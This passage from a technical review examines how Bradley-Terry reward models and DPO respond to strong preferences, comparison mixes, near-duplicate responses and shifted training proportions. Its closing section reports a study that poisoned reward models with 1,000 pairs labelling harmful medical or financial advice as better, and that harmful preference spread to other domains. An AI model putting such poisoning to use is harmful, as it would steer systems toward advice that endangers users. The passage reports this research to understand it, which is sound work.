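Sampling error also matters for judging whether the differences in Xu and Kankanhalli's example are realistic. If the true probability is 0.99, about 97% of samples of 1,000 comparisons contain between 4 and 17 dissenting votes, which puts the estimated probability between 0.983 and 0.996. That range excludes both Model A and Model B. A sample of 100 comparisons has a 37% chance of containing no dissenting votes, a 37% chance of containing one, and a 26% chance of containing two or more.

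Suppose $k$ beat $j$ in exactly 2 of 100 comparisons, and $k$ was also compared with $i$ 100 times. If $k$ beat $i$ twice, the fitted probability of $i$ over $j$ is 0.50. If $k$ beat $i$ once, it is 0.67, and if $k$ never beat $i$, it is 1. Changing two labels out of 200 therefore moves the prediction from 0.50 to 1. These datasets do imply very different odds, but in a small dataset the difference may be due to only one or two labels.

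### When the score gap is infinite

If $i$ wins all 100 of its comparisons with $k$, the best fit without regularisation is a probability of exactly 1, which requires an infinite score gap. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe this as a drawback of the model itself.

In 1957 Ford gave the exact condition for a finite estimate. However one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten an option in the other at least once. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this using a graph with an arrow from each option to every option it has beaten. The estimate is finite, and unique up to a constant added to all the scores, exactly when every option can be reached from every other by following the arrows. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized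 Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit Zermelo with proving the same result in 1929. They stress that comparisons linking all the options aren't enough, because the outcomes matter too.

In the three-option example, Ford's condition requires at least one dissenting vote in each observed pair. With 100 comparisons per pair, the condition has about a 45% chance of failing. If neither pair has any dissent, $i$ and $j$ are both infinitely better than $k$, and the data don't determine the preference between $i$ and $j$.

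Comparing $i$ and $j$ directly can fix this. If $k$ has beaten $j$ once and $j$ has beaten $i$ once, the arrows lead from $k$ to $i$ through $j$, so the gap between $i$ and $k$ is finite even though $k$ has never beaten $i$.

*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) shows that, for $n$ options with at least $L$ comparisons of each compared pair, the chance of a finite estimate is at least $1 - n(n-1)\left(\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\right)^L$. Here $\kappa$ is the ratio of the greatest strength to the least, and an option's strength is $e$ raised to its score. In the example, $\kappa$ is 99, and the guarantee reaches 95% only at about 480 comparisons per pair. The bound is conservative, but it shows how quickly the need for data grows as preferences become stronger.

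Some datasets contain no disagreement because of how they are built. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses datasets in which a judge picks the best of several responses according to a fixed underlying reward, so the better response wins every time the same pair occurs. If the class of reward functions is unbounded, widening the gap between the rewards assigned to the better and worse responses can always lower the loss further, even with unlimited data.

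### Margin and connectivity

Strong preferences are uninformative about the size of score gaps, but developers still value clear-cut comparisons because they make it easier to get the order right.

If the better of two options has a true probability of 0.6 of winning each of 100 comparisons, the score gap is 0.41 with a standard error of 0.20, and the better option has roughly a 3% chance of failing to win a majority. At a true probability of 0.99, the gap is 4.6 and its standard error is about 1.0 by the same approximation. The standard error is five times as large, but the better option is almost certain to win a majority.

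To define a small change precisely, Pukdee and colleagues compare the margin of a pair, which is the difference between its true scores, with the error in the model's estimate of that difference. If the error is smaller than the margin, the model ranks the pair correctly.

Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons constrain the model's scores on test responses. It is the lowest value that a certain ratio can take for any two reward functions the model could represent. The numerator is the average squared disagreement between the two functions about score differences on the training pairs. The denominator is the variance, across test responses, of the difference between their scores. When connectivity is low, two reward functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still differ widely on the test responses.

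For these three options, connectivity is 1.5 if annotators compare only the two observed pairs, each equally often. The two reward functions that give this lowest value differ only in how they score $i$ against $j$. Connectivity doubles to 3 if annotators compare all three pairs equally often.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. With high probability,

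$$\text{accuracy} \;\geq\; \max_{t>0}\left[\Pr(\text{margin} \geq t) - \frac{C}{t^2\,\lambda}\right]$$

where $\lambda$ is the connectivity and $C$ depends on the flexibility of the model and the amount of data. With more data $C$ falls. Wide margins help because $t$ can then be large without many test pairs falling below it.

Wide margins also weaken the guarantee in the same theorem. Its proof converts excess loss into error in the score gap by dividing by the lowest curvature of the loss, which is $p(1-p)$. If the largest possible gap grows from 4.6 to 9.2, the lowest curvature falls from about 0.01 to 0.0001, and $C$ grows by a factor of about 100 or more. Sun and colleagues' bound on the error in a score difference for neural reward models is also proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, so they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

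*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) shows how much clear preferences help in choosing the best response. It bounds regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated score. Without any assumption about how clear preferences are, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the squared error in the reward. As preferences become perfectly clear, the bound becomes proportional to the squared error itself. Leaving constants aside, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

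None of this protects the unseen preference in the example. Only the margin of the pair being ranked helps, and the true gap between $i$ and $j$ is just 0.70.

Pukdee and colleagues tested their theory on 16 artificial items, with true scores computed by a small neural network. When they spread the scores out evenly without changing the order, models trained on the new scores ranked pairs more accurately. The gain was largest with little data and on pairs whose original scores were closest. They then varied how they drew the rejected responses. Drawing mostly very bad or very good ones cut connectivity from a peak of about 4 to 0.03 or less and lowered accuracy. Raising connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins between scores were already wide.

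These experiments mostly concern moderate preferences, since the original scores lie between −1 and 1 and no probability exceeds 0.88. Even so, when the data fitted the Bradley-Terry form exactly, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons and still 2.8 points with 131,072.

In the test on real data, four linear scoring layers were trained on a fixed language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. All four were tested on the same comparisons, which came from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, and had been relabelled by another reward model.

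| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but higher accuracy than the two safety-focused datasets, which fits the claim that connectivity matters. The evidence is thin, though, because UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data, and HH-RLHF has slightly lower accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF despite almost four times the connectivity. The margins are also learned, and labels constrain their size only weakly when the labels are strong or scarce.

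### From a table of scores to a neural network

The calculations for $i$, $j$ and $k$ treat each option's score as a separate entry in a table. If scores were treated this way in a typical preference dataset, where most responses appear in only one comparison, Ford's condition would fail for every pair and every fitted gap would be infinite.

Neural reward models avoid this by scoring features that responses share. Suppose 1,000 different prompts each have one safe and one dangerous response, and ten votes in total favour the dangerous one. A model that has learned to recognise danger can pool those ten votes, which then limit the weight it gives to danger, much as ten dissenting votes on a single pair limit the gap between its two scores. Sampling error then applies to features, and it is largest for those that rarely differ between the two responses in a training pair.

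Connectivity extends to this case. For the linear scoring layers in the table, it can be computed from how the features vary in the training and test comparisons, and it would equal 1 if they varied identically in both. UltraFeedback's value is 0.0009, which means two linear layers can have an average squared disagreement about 1,100 times as large on the test pairs as on the training pairs. This is a worst case, and ordinary training may never produce two such layers. More flexible models can disagree in at least as many ways, so their connectivity is the same or lower.

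Infinite estimates can also occur with shared features. Butler and Whelan note that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of logistic regression. In a linear model of this kind, if some set of weights ranks every training pair correctly, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. The same can happen in a large network, which can often fit every label in its training data.

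Shared features can also make a model more stable than the three-option example suggests. Two good answers about descaling a kettle have much in common, so if a model exaggerates how bad sandpaper is, both answers' leads over the sandpaper answer will tend to grow by a similar amount. The preference between the two good answers then stays almost the same. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks usually behave this way.

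## How the choice of responses to compare changes the learned reward

A reward model can be sensitive to which responses are compared, even when every preference is moderate. It gives each response a single score, and there are far more pairs than responses, so the scores can rarely match real preferences exactly. Pukdee and colleagues showed that training finds the closest fit on average over the compared pairs. The pairs that annotators compare most often therefore have the most influence on the fit. If developers change which responses they pair, the learned reward changes even if nobody's preferences do.

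### One set of preferences, five rewards

*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, here called $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. Annotators prefer $Y$ to $X$ 90% of the time and $Z$ to $X$ two thirds of the time, and they split evenly between $Y$ and $Z$. No set of scores fits all three rates, because odds of 9 to 1 for $Y$ over $X$ and 2 to 1 for $Z$ over $X$ imply odds of 4.5 to 1 for $Y$ over $Z$, rather than even odds.

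The table shows the best fit for several mixes of comparisons, assuming unlimited data and with the score of $X$ set to 0.

| Share of comparisons ($XY$, $XZ$, $YZ$) | Score of $Y$ | Score of $Z$ | $Y$ beats $X$ | $Z$ beats $X$ | $Y$ beats $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' preferences | – | – | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| One third each | 1.47 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 2.02 | 1.44 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
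| 50%, 50%, none | 2.20 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 50%, none, 50% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| None, 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The same annotators can thus produce a reward that scores $Y$ well above $Z$ or one that scores them equally. In the last three rows, the model matches every pair in its data exactly, so we cannot detect its error on the missing pair from the loss or from accuracy on similar comparisons.

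Adding up log-odds around the loop explains the pattern. By Luce's Product Rule, the log-odds of $Y$ over $X$, $X$ over $Z$ and $Z$ over $Y$ sum to zero for any set of scores. The annotators' log-odds are 2.20, −0.69 and 0, which sum to 1.50. Training must spread this discrepancy over the three pairs. At the best fit, multiplying the error in each pair's predicted probability by that pair's share of the comparisons gives the same value for all three, so most of the error falls on the rarely compared pairs. With three options, changing how often each pair is compared can move a score gap by at most the discrepancy, here 1.50.

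Nath and colleagues suggest that the score of $Z$ may be $\log 2$, or 0.69, if comparisons of $X$ with $Y$ dominate the data. But $Z$ still scores 1.44 in the 80% row, so that isn't enough. The score falls to 0.69 only if annotators hardly ever compare $Y$ with $Z$.

This matters for the paper's further argument that the policy with the highest reward can differ from the policy people prefer. In that argument, policies must produce $X$ exactly twice as often as $Y$. With scores of 0 for $X$, 2.20 for $Y$ and 0.69 for $Z$, mixing $X$ and $Y$ in this ratio gives an average reward of 0.73, slightly more than always giving $Z$. Yet people prefer $Z$ to the mixture 61% of the time. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the mixture's average reward falls to 0.49 and $Z$ scores 1.12, so the policy people prefer also has the higher reward.

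Nath and colleagues also prove a general result, extending an argument by Munos and colleagues. If the best Bradley-Terry fit gets any pair wrong, some other distribution over the same responses leads to a different reward. The proof shows only that such a distribution exists, not how much the reward differs.

### Rewards follow average win rates

When comparisons come from a common pool of responses, there is a simple rule for the order of the learned scores. Suppose the pool has $m$ responses, annotators compare every pair equally often, the data are unlimited and each response has its own free score. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives, for each response $x$,

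$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} p(x \succ y) \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{m}\, r(x)$$

The left side is the average win rate of $x$ in the data, and the first term on the right is the average win rate the model predicts. The last term comes from a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that keeps scores finite. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) derives this equation, though it prints $\lambda$ where its loss gives $\lambda/m$. The right side rises with $r(x)$, so a response with a higher average win rate always gets a higher score.

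Average win rate is the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the result to RLHF, but it is much older. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the underlying equation back to Zermelo. Their short proof covers candidates drawn from any distribution, with the win rate averaged over that distribution. A response's rank therefore depends on which responses it is compared with. If a developer replaces the language model that generates the candidates, two responses can switch order even though annotators would still judge that pair the same way.

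Siththaranjan and colleagues explain why misfit is common. Annotators' choices often depend on "hidden context", their term for information the reward model isn't given, such as the annotator's identity or the task instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but a single reward model trained on both isn't given the criterion used for each comparison. Even if each annotator is consistent, there may be no set of scores that fits the pooled preferences.

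The Borda count also ignores how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to give less information about the grant. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the grant. Halpern and colleagues note that some developers replace annotators' split votes with the majority's choice before training. This replaces the Borda count with a rule that ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

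### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in many wordings, so a pool of generated responses may contain ten versions of one answer and only one of another. In voting theory, a rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate cannot change the outcome. Procaccia and colleagues adapt this idea to reward models, using a measure of distance between responses, such as embedding distance.

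They call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-duplicate of an existing response barely changes the scores. More precisely, for any set of responses and any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there must be a distance $\epsilon > 0$ such that when a new response is added within $\epsilon$ of an existing one, the two get scores within $\delta$ of each other and no existing response's score moves by more than $\delta$. The condition applies only when the data reflect the population's true preferences, because in a small dataset an extra response may add real information.

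Standard Bradley-Terry training fails this test. The counterexample has three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and three groups of annotators. From best to worst, 40% of annotators rank the responses $a$, $b$, $c$, 30% rank them $c$, $a$, $b$, and 30% rank them $b$, $c$, $a$. Within each group, choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with scores of 4.6, 2.3 and 0, from first to last. Over the whole population, $a$ beats $b$ 64% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ 64% of the time, and $c$ beats $a$ 55% of the time.

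A response's Borda total is the sum of its chances of beating each response in the pool, counting 0.5 for itself. Response $a$ comes first with 1.59, ahead of $b$ with 1.50 and $c$ with 1.41. Adding an exact copy of $c$ raises $b$'s total by 0.64, to 2.14, but raises $a$'s by only 0.45, to 2.04, because $b$ usually beats $c$ and $a$ usually loses to it. The reward model now ranks $b$ first.

Adding the copy changes the scores only modestly. Without a penalty on large scores, $a$ leads $b$ by 0.12 before the copy is added and trails by 0.10 afterwards, so the predicted chance that $a$ beats $b$ falls from 0.53 to 0.48. Best-of-$n$ selection would nonetheless return a different response. Under RLHF, the effect depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the reward learned without the copy multiplies the policy's odds of producing $a$ instead of $b$ by 11, while the reward learned with it divides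 them by 7. As more copies are added, comparisons with $c$ outweigh the rest, and the predicted chance that $a$ beats $b$ falls towards 0.32, although 64% of people prefer $a$.

### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

The remedy that Procaccia and colleagues propose is to give crowded responses less weight. Imagine the space of all possible responses and assign each point in it to the nearest response in the dataset. The weight $w(x)$ is the share of the space that falls to $x$. The weighted loss is

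$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x\succ y)\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

In a unit square, responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response drops to 0.025 and the near-duplicate gets 0.395, for a combined 0.42. The near-duplicate thus takes most of its weight from the response it resembles. In the counterexample, $c$ and its copy would split $c$'s weight, and $a$ would stay in first place.

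Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones, provided that no annotator's reward changes faster than some fixed rate as responses move apart. Their bound on the change in scores is proportional to the square root of the distance between the clones, and its constant grows as the penalty $\lambda$ weakens and as the smallest weight in the dataset shrinks. With thousands of responses, the smallest weight must be tiny, so the bound could allow large changes in scores for any realistic paraphrase.

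The method also requires developers to choose what counts as similar. The weighted loss approximates the ordinary loss on responses spread evenly over the whole space, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the result depends on the embedding, the distance measure and the boundaries of that space. Developers would no longer have to remove duplicates, but they would have to justify those three choices.

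Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on answers to the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote short descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and it also simulated the annotators. The simulated population had the same structure as the counterexample, with romance, art and food in place of $a$, $b$ and $c$. For the second dataset, the researchers added a fourth topic, "restaurants", which is nearly a copy of food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons of freshly written responses. The reward models were small neural networks that took text embeddings as input, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 training runs.

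With standard training, romance had the highest average reward on the original data and art had the highest on the data with restaurants. With weighted training, the average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same. Romance remained highest under both definitions of the response space that the researchers tried.

The experiment's results agree with the theory, but they are weaker evidence than 20 runs might suggest, because repeated training averages out the randomness of training but not the luck of drawing only one dataset of each kind. Procaccia and colleagues argue that datasets of this size rule out chance as the only explanation for the change. But if the simulated annotators had always followed their stated interests, romance would lead art by 5 percentage points of average win rate in the original data, and art would lead romance by about 7 in the other dataset, each with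 a standard error of about 4 points. They also acknowledge that answers to the plain request would probably not divide so sharply by topic, and that they don't know how common harmful clones are in practice.

### Adding one comparison

The smallest change to a mix is a single extra comparison. One might expect a vote for $y$ over $z$ always to help $y$. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, prove a narrower claim, which covers both ordinary reward models and DPO. If training has reached a strict minimum of the loss, and someone adds the comparison with a very small weight $\epsilon$, then the score gap between $y$ and $z$ widens. For the Bradley-Terry loss the change is approximately

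$$\epsilon\,\sigma(-s)\; g^{\top} H^{-1} g$$

where $s$ is the current gap, $g$ is the direction in which the parameters widen it fastest, and $H$ is the matrix of the loss's curvature. All the factors are positive. The first factor after $\epsilon$ is the probability the model gives to the opposite choice, so a vote that merely confirms a near-certain preference does little. The rest is large when the existing data barely constrain the gap. If each response has its own free score, it equals the effective resistance between $y$ and $z$ in the electrical network described earlier.

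The result does not extend to $y$'s own score or to its standing against other responses. Suppose a reward model scored responses only by length, and annotators preferred a 100-word answer to a 200-word one. The model would learn to penalise length, which would raise the 100-word answer's score relative to the 200-word answer's. But the 100-word answer's own score would fall, and it would fall relative to that of a 50-word answer that nobody had compared with it. This happens because the model scores responses through shared features. Bareilles and colleagues show that it cannot happen when every response has a free score, in which case a vote for $y$ never reduces its lead over any other response.

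The problem also occurs in practice. Bareilles and colleagues trained six Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, by DPO on UltraFeedback and measured scores before and after each training step. Sometimes the chosen response's score fell, and sometimes the rejected one's rose. The measurements illustrate the problem but don't test the proof, because they show the effects of single steps and the theorem concerns a finished model.

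Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues about reward models that are linear in fixed features. For some populations, such a model ranks a response above one that every annotator preferred to it. The model uses the same weights for all comparisons, so many comparisons that push the weights in one direction can outweigh the unanimous pair. This can't happen when each response has its own independent score, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher average win rate.

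### A model that reached the predicted optimum

These theorems describe the best possible fit, which a real network might never reach. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that predicts the results of an action instead of scoring answers. A simulated robot arm pushed a cube past an object it was supposed to avoid, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters gave probabilities for 12 possible outcomes. The researchers calculated the true frequencies by simulating 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error for every push. The model was accurate at the start, with estimates of the chance of a hazard that were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

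Shi and colleagues then trained the model on comparisons. A judge saw two candidate outcomes and picked the one closer to what actually happened. They used a Bradley-Terry loss, with the model's log-probabilities as scores. With 64 comparisons for each push, the probability the model gave to outcomes that never occurred rose from 0.8% to 39% in one run and 43% in another. The judge can still pick an outcome that never occurs if it is closer to the real one than the other candidate is, and each time this happens, training raises that outcome's score.

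Before training, the researchers had calculated that the best fit would put 37.9% of the probability on such outcomes. Training on more comparisons moved the model toward this fit without making it more accurate. When they used a loss that accounted for the judge's rule, the model trained on the same comparisons put less than 1% of the probability on these outcomes.

The choice of candidates mattered less than one might expect from the theorems. Shi and colleagues repeated the training with four other ways of drawing the candidate outcomes, and the misplaced probability stayed between 35% and 41%. The effect on utility varied more. When the model decided whether to push using a risk threshold set before the feedback, its utility per decision was about 2 to 7 percentage points lower than that of the model trained with the better loss function. Resetting the threshold removed most of this difference,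 but doing so required the true frequencies.

A chatbot's reward model serves a different purpose, since nobody expects its scores to measure how often an answer occurs. The experiment also used one small model, one task and one judge. Still, the trained network came close to an optimum calculated in advance, so the optimum can be a useful guide to what training will produce.

### The size of the effect in ordinary datasets

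How much the mix of comparisons affects a real reward model depends on how poorly the model fits real preferences. For three responses, the discrepancy around the loop shows the size of the misfit. It is 1.50 in Nath and colleagues' table and 1.34 in the clone counterexample, but the researchers constructed both examples to make a point. Measuring it in real data would require many judgements of each pair among the same three responses, and typical preference datasets have only one judgement per pair.

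Other statistics, such as the share of tied pairs, are poor substitutes. The Bradley-Terry model can represent a tie by giving both responses equal scores, and a tie causes misfit only when it conflicts with how the two responses compare with other responses. Nath and colleagues instead treat near-even preferences as something the model cannot capture, and they found that about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback have equally rated responses.

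The results on Borda counts and clones also assume that each response's score can be set independently and that every pair is compared an unlimited number of times. In an ordinary dataset, a surplus of similar answers affects the learned reward through features they share with answers to thousands of other prompts. The effect might average out across prompts, or it might build up if the same style is overrepresented everywhere. To find out which, researchers would have to hold people's preferences fixed, vary only which responses are paired, and train full-sized reward models on the resulting datasets.

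## Experiments that change the preferences in the training data

Xu and Kankanhalli changed the preferences themselves, but not the pairing of options, to test whether language models trained on strong preferences show the sensitivity that their theorem describes. They invented preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird so that they could set each proportion exactly.

### Three animals and a missing comparison

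Each training example contains a question asking which of two animals the model prefers, along with a chosen answer and a rejected one. In every dataset, the first animal beats the second in 99% of their comparisons. The second beats the third in anywhere from 0% to 100% of theirs, depending on the dataset, in steps of 5 percentage points. No example compares the first animal with the third.

Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with DPO for one pass through each dataset. A language model may already favour dogs over birds, so they used all six orderings of the animals. They repeated each run with three random seeds, for 378 runs in total. They then asked each trained model to choose between the first and third animals, and between the second and third, 200 times each.

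The probability that a trained model chose one option over another shifted from near 0 to near 1 after relatively small changes in the training proportions. Models that agreed on one of the two measured preferences could also differ widely on the other. An estimate from 200 answers has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain shifts this large. The same experiment on zephyr-7b-alpha, another open chat model, gave similar results.

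As a control, Xu and Kankanhalli lowered the first preference from 0.99 to 0.5 and trained Llama again. The unseen preference tended to change in proportion to the second preference, and the abrupt shifts were less prominent. The animals, the wording and the training method were unchanged, so the result suggests that the strong first preference contributed to the shifts.

### Where the jump should have been

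Luce's Product Rule predicts the whole curve. If the first animal is preferred to the second with probability 0.99, the odds that the first is preferred to the third are 99 times the odds that the second is preferred to the third.

| Second animal beats third | Predicted: first beats third | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 2.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.8 |
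| 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The unseen preference should rise from 0.5 to about 0.92 as the second preference goes from 0.01 to 0.10, and then level off. Above about 0.09, the unseen preference should change more slowly than the second preference. Most of the predicted rise falls between the first two datasets, at 0 and 0.05, so datasets spaced more closely near zero would have tested the prediction better.

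The flat part of the curve also weakens the finding that models with the same unseen preference could differ on the second preference. As the second preference rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the predicted unseen preference rises by only 0.03, which is hard to detect with 200 answers. Some models should therefore look identical on the unseen preference but differ on the second, even where the theorem predicts no sensitivity.

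Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some of the large changes occurred outside the predicted regions, and suggest that biases in the language model or difficulties in optimisation may be responsible. They argue that these cases don't contradict their conclusions, because the analysis depends only on the trained model's probabilities and not on how training went. But if those probabilities followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the curve would hold however badly training had gone. Large changes outside the predicted regions, measured by the trained model's own probabilities, therefore mean that its answers don't follow the formula.

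Poor optimisation could still explain a jump in the wrong place relative to the training proportions. The predicted curve crosses 0.5 where the second preference equals one minus the first. If training had left the first preference at 0.8 instead of 0.99, the crossing would move from 0.01 to 0.2. Xu and Kankanhalli measured the other two preferences after training but not the first.

The DPO setting $\beta$, which was 0.1, is another possible cause. As in RLHF, a small $\beta$ magnifies score differences. At the optimum of the DPO loss, the policy's odds depend on the odds in the labels raised to the power $1/\beta$, which here is 10. At that optimum, a model that began indifferent between two animals would choose the first 12% of the time after training on a 45–55 split, and 88% of the time after training on a 55–45 split. Two steps in the data could thus produce a very large shift on a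 pair that the data compare directly, without any strong preference, though a single pass through the data may stop well short of the optimum. The control used the same $\beta$, so its milder changes suggest that $\beta$ isn't the whole explanation. They don't rule it out, because $\beta$ affects both measured preferences equally, so the two could rise steeply together and still look proportional.

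The lemma concerns three responses to the same prompt, but in this experiment each pair of animals has its own questions. The implicit reward for "I prefer the dog" can therefore differ between a question about dogs and birds and a question about dogs and cats, so the DPO loss does not force the unseen preference to follow from the other two. Any connection arises because the network generalises from one question to another, and the result need not match the product of the odds.

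The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong preference in the training data can abruptly change a language model's other preferences, but weak evidence that the formula predicts where these changes will occur.

### Mixing two groups' opinions

Survey opinions provide a more realistic test of changing proportions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Pew Research Center questions on which two groups of Americans give different majority answers. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they built eleven training sets in which the first group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points.

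They trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, using five sequences of training stages. Each sequence began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. One sequence used only SFT. The others continued with DPO, with GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers against one another), or with both in either order. The data was balanced in every stage except the last.

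Half of the questions appeared in training, each in 25 reworded versions, and half did not. Liu and colleagues took the questions on which a model gave either group's majority answer and calculated the share of those answers that matched the first group's. The model has amplified the imbalance if this share is further from 50% than the training mix was, in the same direction. The table averages their results over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unbalanced mixes from 10% to 90%. A model that always agreed with the larger side would have an average amplification of 25 points.

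| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 points | −5.0 points |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On the covered questions, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and path. With SFT alone, it ranged from 13 to 17 points. For instance, raising the share of Democratic answers in the examples by 20 points, from 40% to 60%, raised the share of questions on which Llama agreed with Democrats by 46 points, from 26% to 72%.

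The Bradley-Terry model can't be the main cause of the amplification, because SFT doesn't use it and amplifies almost as much as DPO. Part of the explanation is how Liu and colleagues scored the answers. They recorded only the option the model gave the highest probability, so a model that put 60% on one answer counted the same as one that put 99% on it. If they assigned the Democratic answers, which made up 60% of the total, at random among the 25 versions of each question, the Democratic answer would be the more common one for about 85% of the questions. A model that learned only the more common answer to each question would then amplify the imbalance more than Llama did. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. It also largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

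Questions that training did not cover test the concern about unseen preferences more directly, and on these the average effect was the reverse. The models moved towards the larger group, so the imbalance spread to new questions, but they usually moved less than the training mix had. Only two of the 45 combinations showed amplification. Most of the movement came between mixes of 30% and 70%, and the models' answers levelled off outside that range. This partly explains the negative averages, so they don't rule out a steep response near an even split.

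The effect of a dataset also depended on earlier training, so two models can finish training on identical data and still favour different groups. Liu and colleagues took eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99% and trained each one again on every mix. A second round of SFT brought all eleven to an even balance when the new data were close to balanced. DPO on balanced data left them near where they had started. With DPO followed by GRPO, four of the eleven Llama models, five of the eleven Qwen models and eight of the eleven OLMo models never reached an even balance on any final mix.

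These preferences even passed to other models through data that contained no opinions. Liu and colleagues took pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings, had them answer questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and trained smaller models on the answers. On average, the smaller models' opinions leaned the same way as those of the model they learned from.

### A thousand harmful comparisons

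The spread was much larger when researchers reversed what the comparisons rewarded. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained two strong open reward models, the Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork-Reward-V2. They trained each on 1,000 pairs of answers to requests for advice, all medical or all financial, and labelled the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. In one pair, a parent asks about a toddler's first seizure with a fever, and the answer labelled better says a doctor's visit is usually unnecessary.

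They tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight areas of advice, including law, sport, relationships and computer security. A different language model wrote these pairs, so that the reward models would be less likely to be recognising a writing style. Before the extra training, neither reward model preferred the harmful answer in any pair. After medical training, the Llama version preferred it in 88% of pairs and the Qwen version in 92%. After financial training, the figures were 98% and 96%. The effect spread least from medicine to relationships, where the Llama version still preferred the harmful answer in 55% of pairs.

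The preference spread less to open-ended questions that were further from the training data. On 800 pairs of answers to eight such questions, the Llama version preferred the harmful answer in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. For the Qwen version, the rates were 24% and 51%. The rates varied widely between questions. The models chose the harmful answer in 69% to 100% of pairs on a question about a husband, but in at most 13% on one about historical figures.

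This experiment changed the content of the preferences rather than slightly changing their proportions. All 1,000 labels favoured harm. The new pairs were few compared with the 26 million originally used to train the Skywork models, but Puri and Prakash trained on them alone, after the original training had ended, so nothing in the new data opposed the change. Even so, the change took more than a few examples. After 10 of the 63 training steps, or about 160 pairs, the Llama version chose the harmful answer in only 8% of test pairs with medical training and 3% with financial training.

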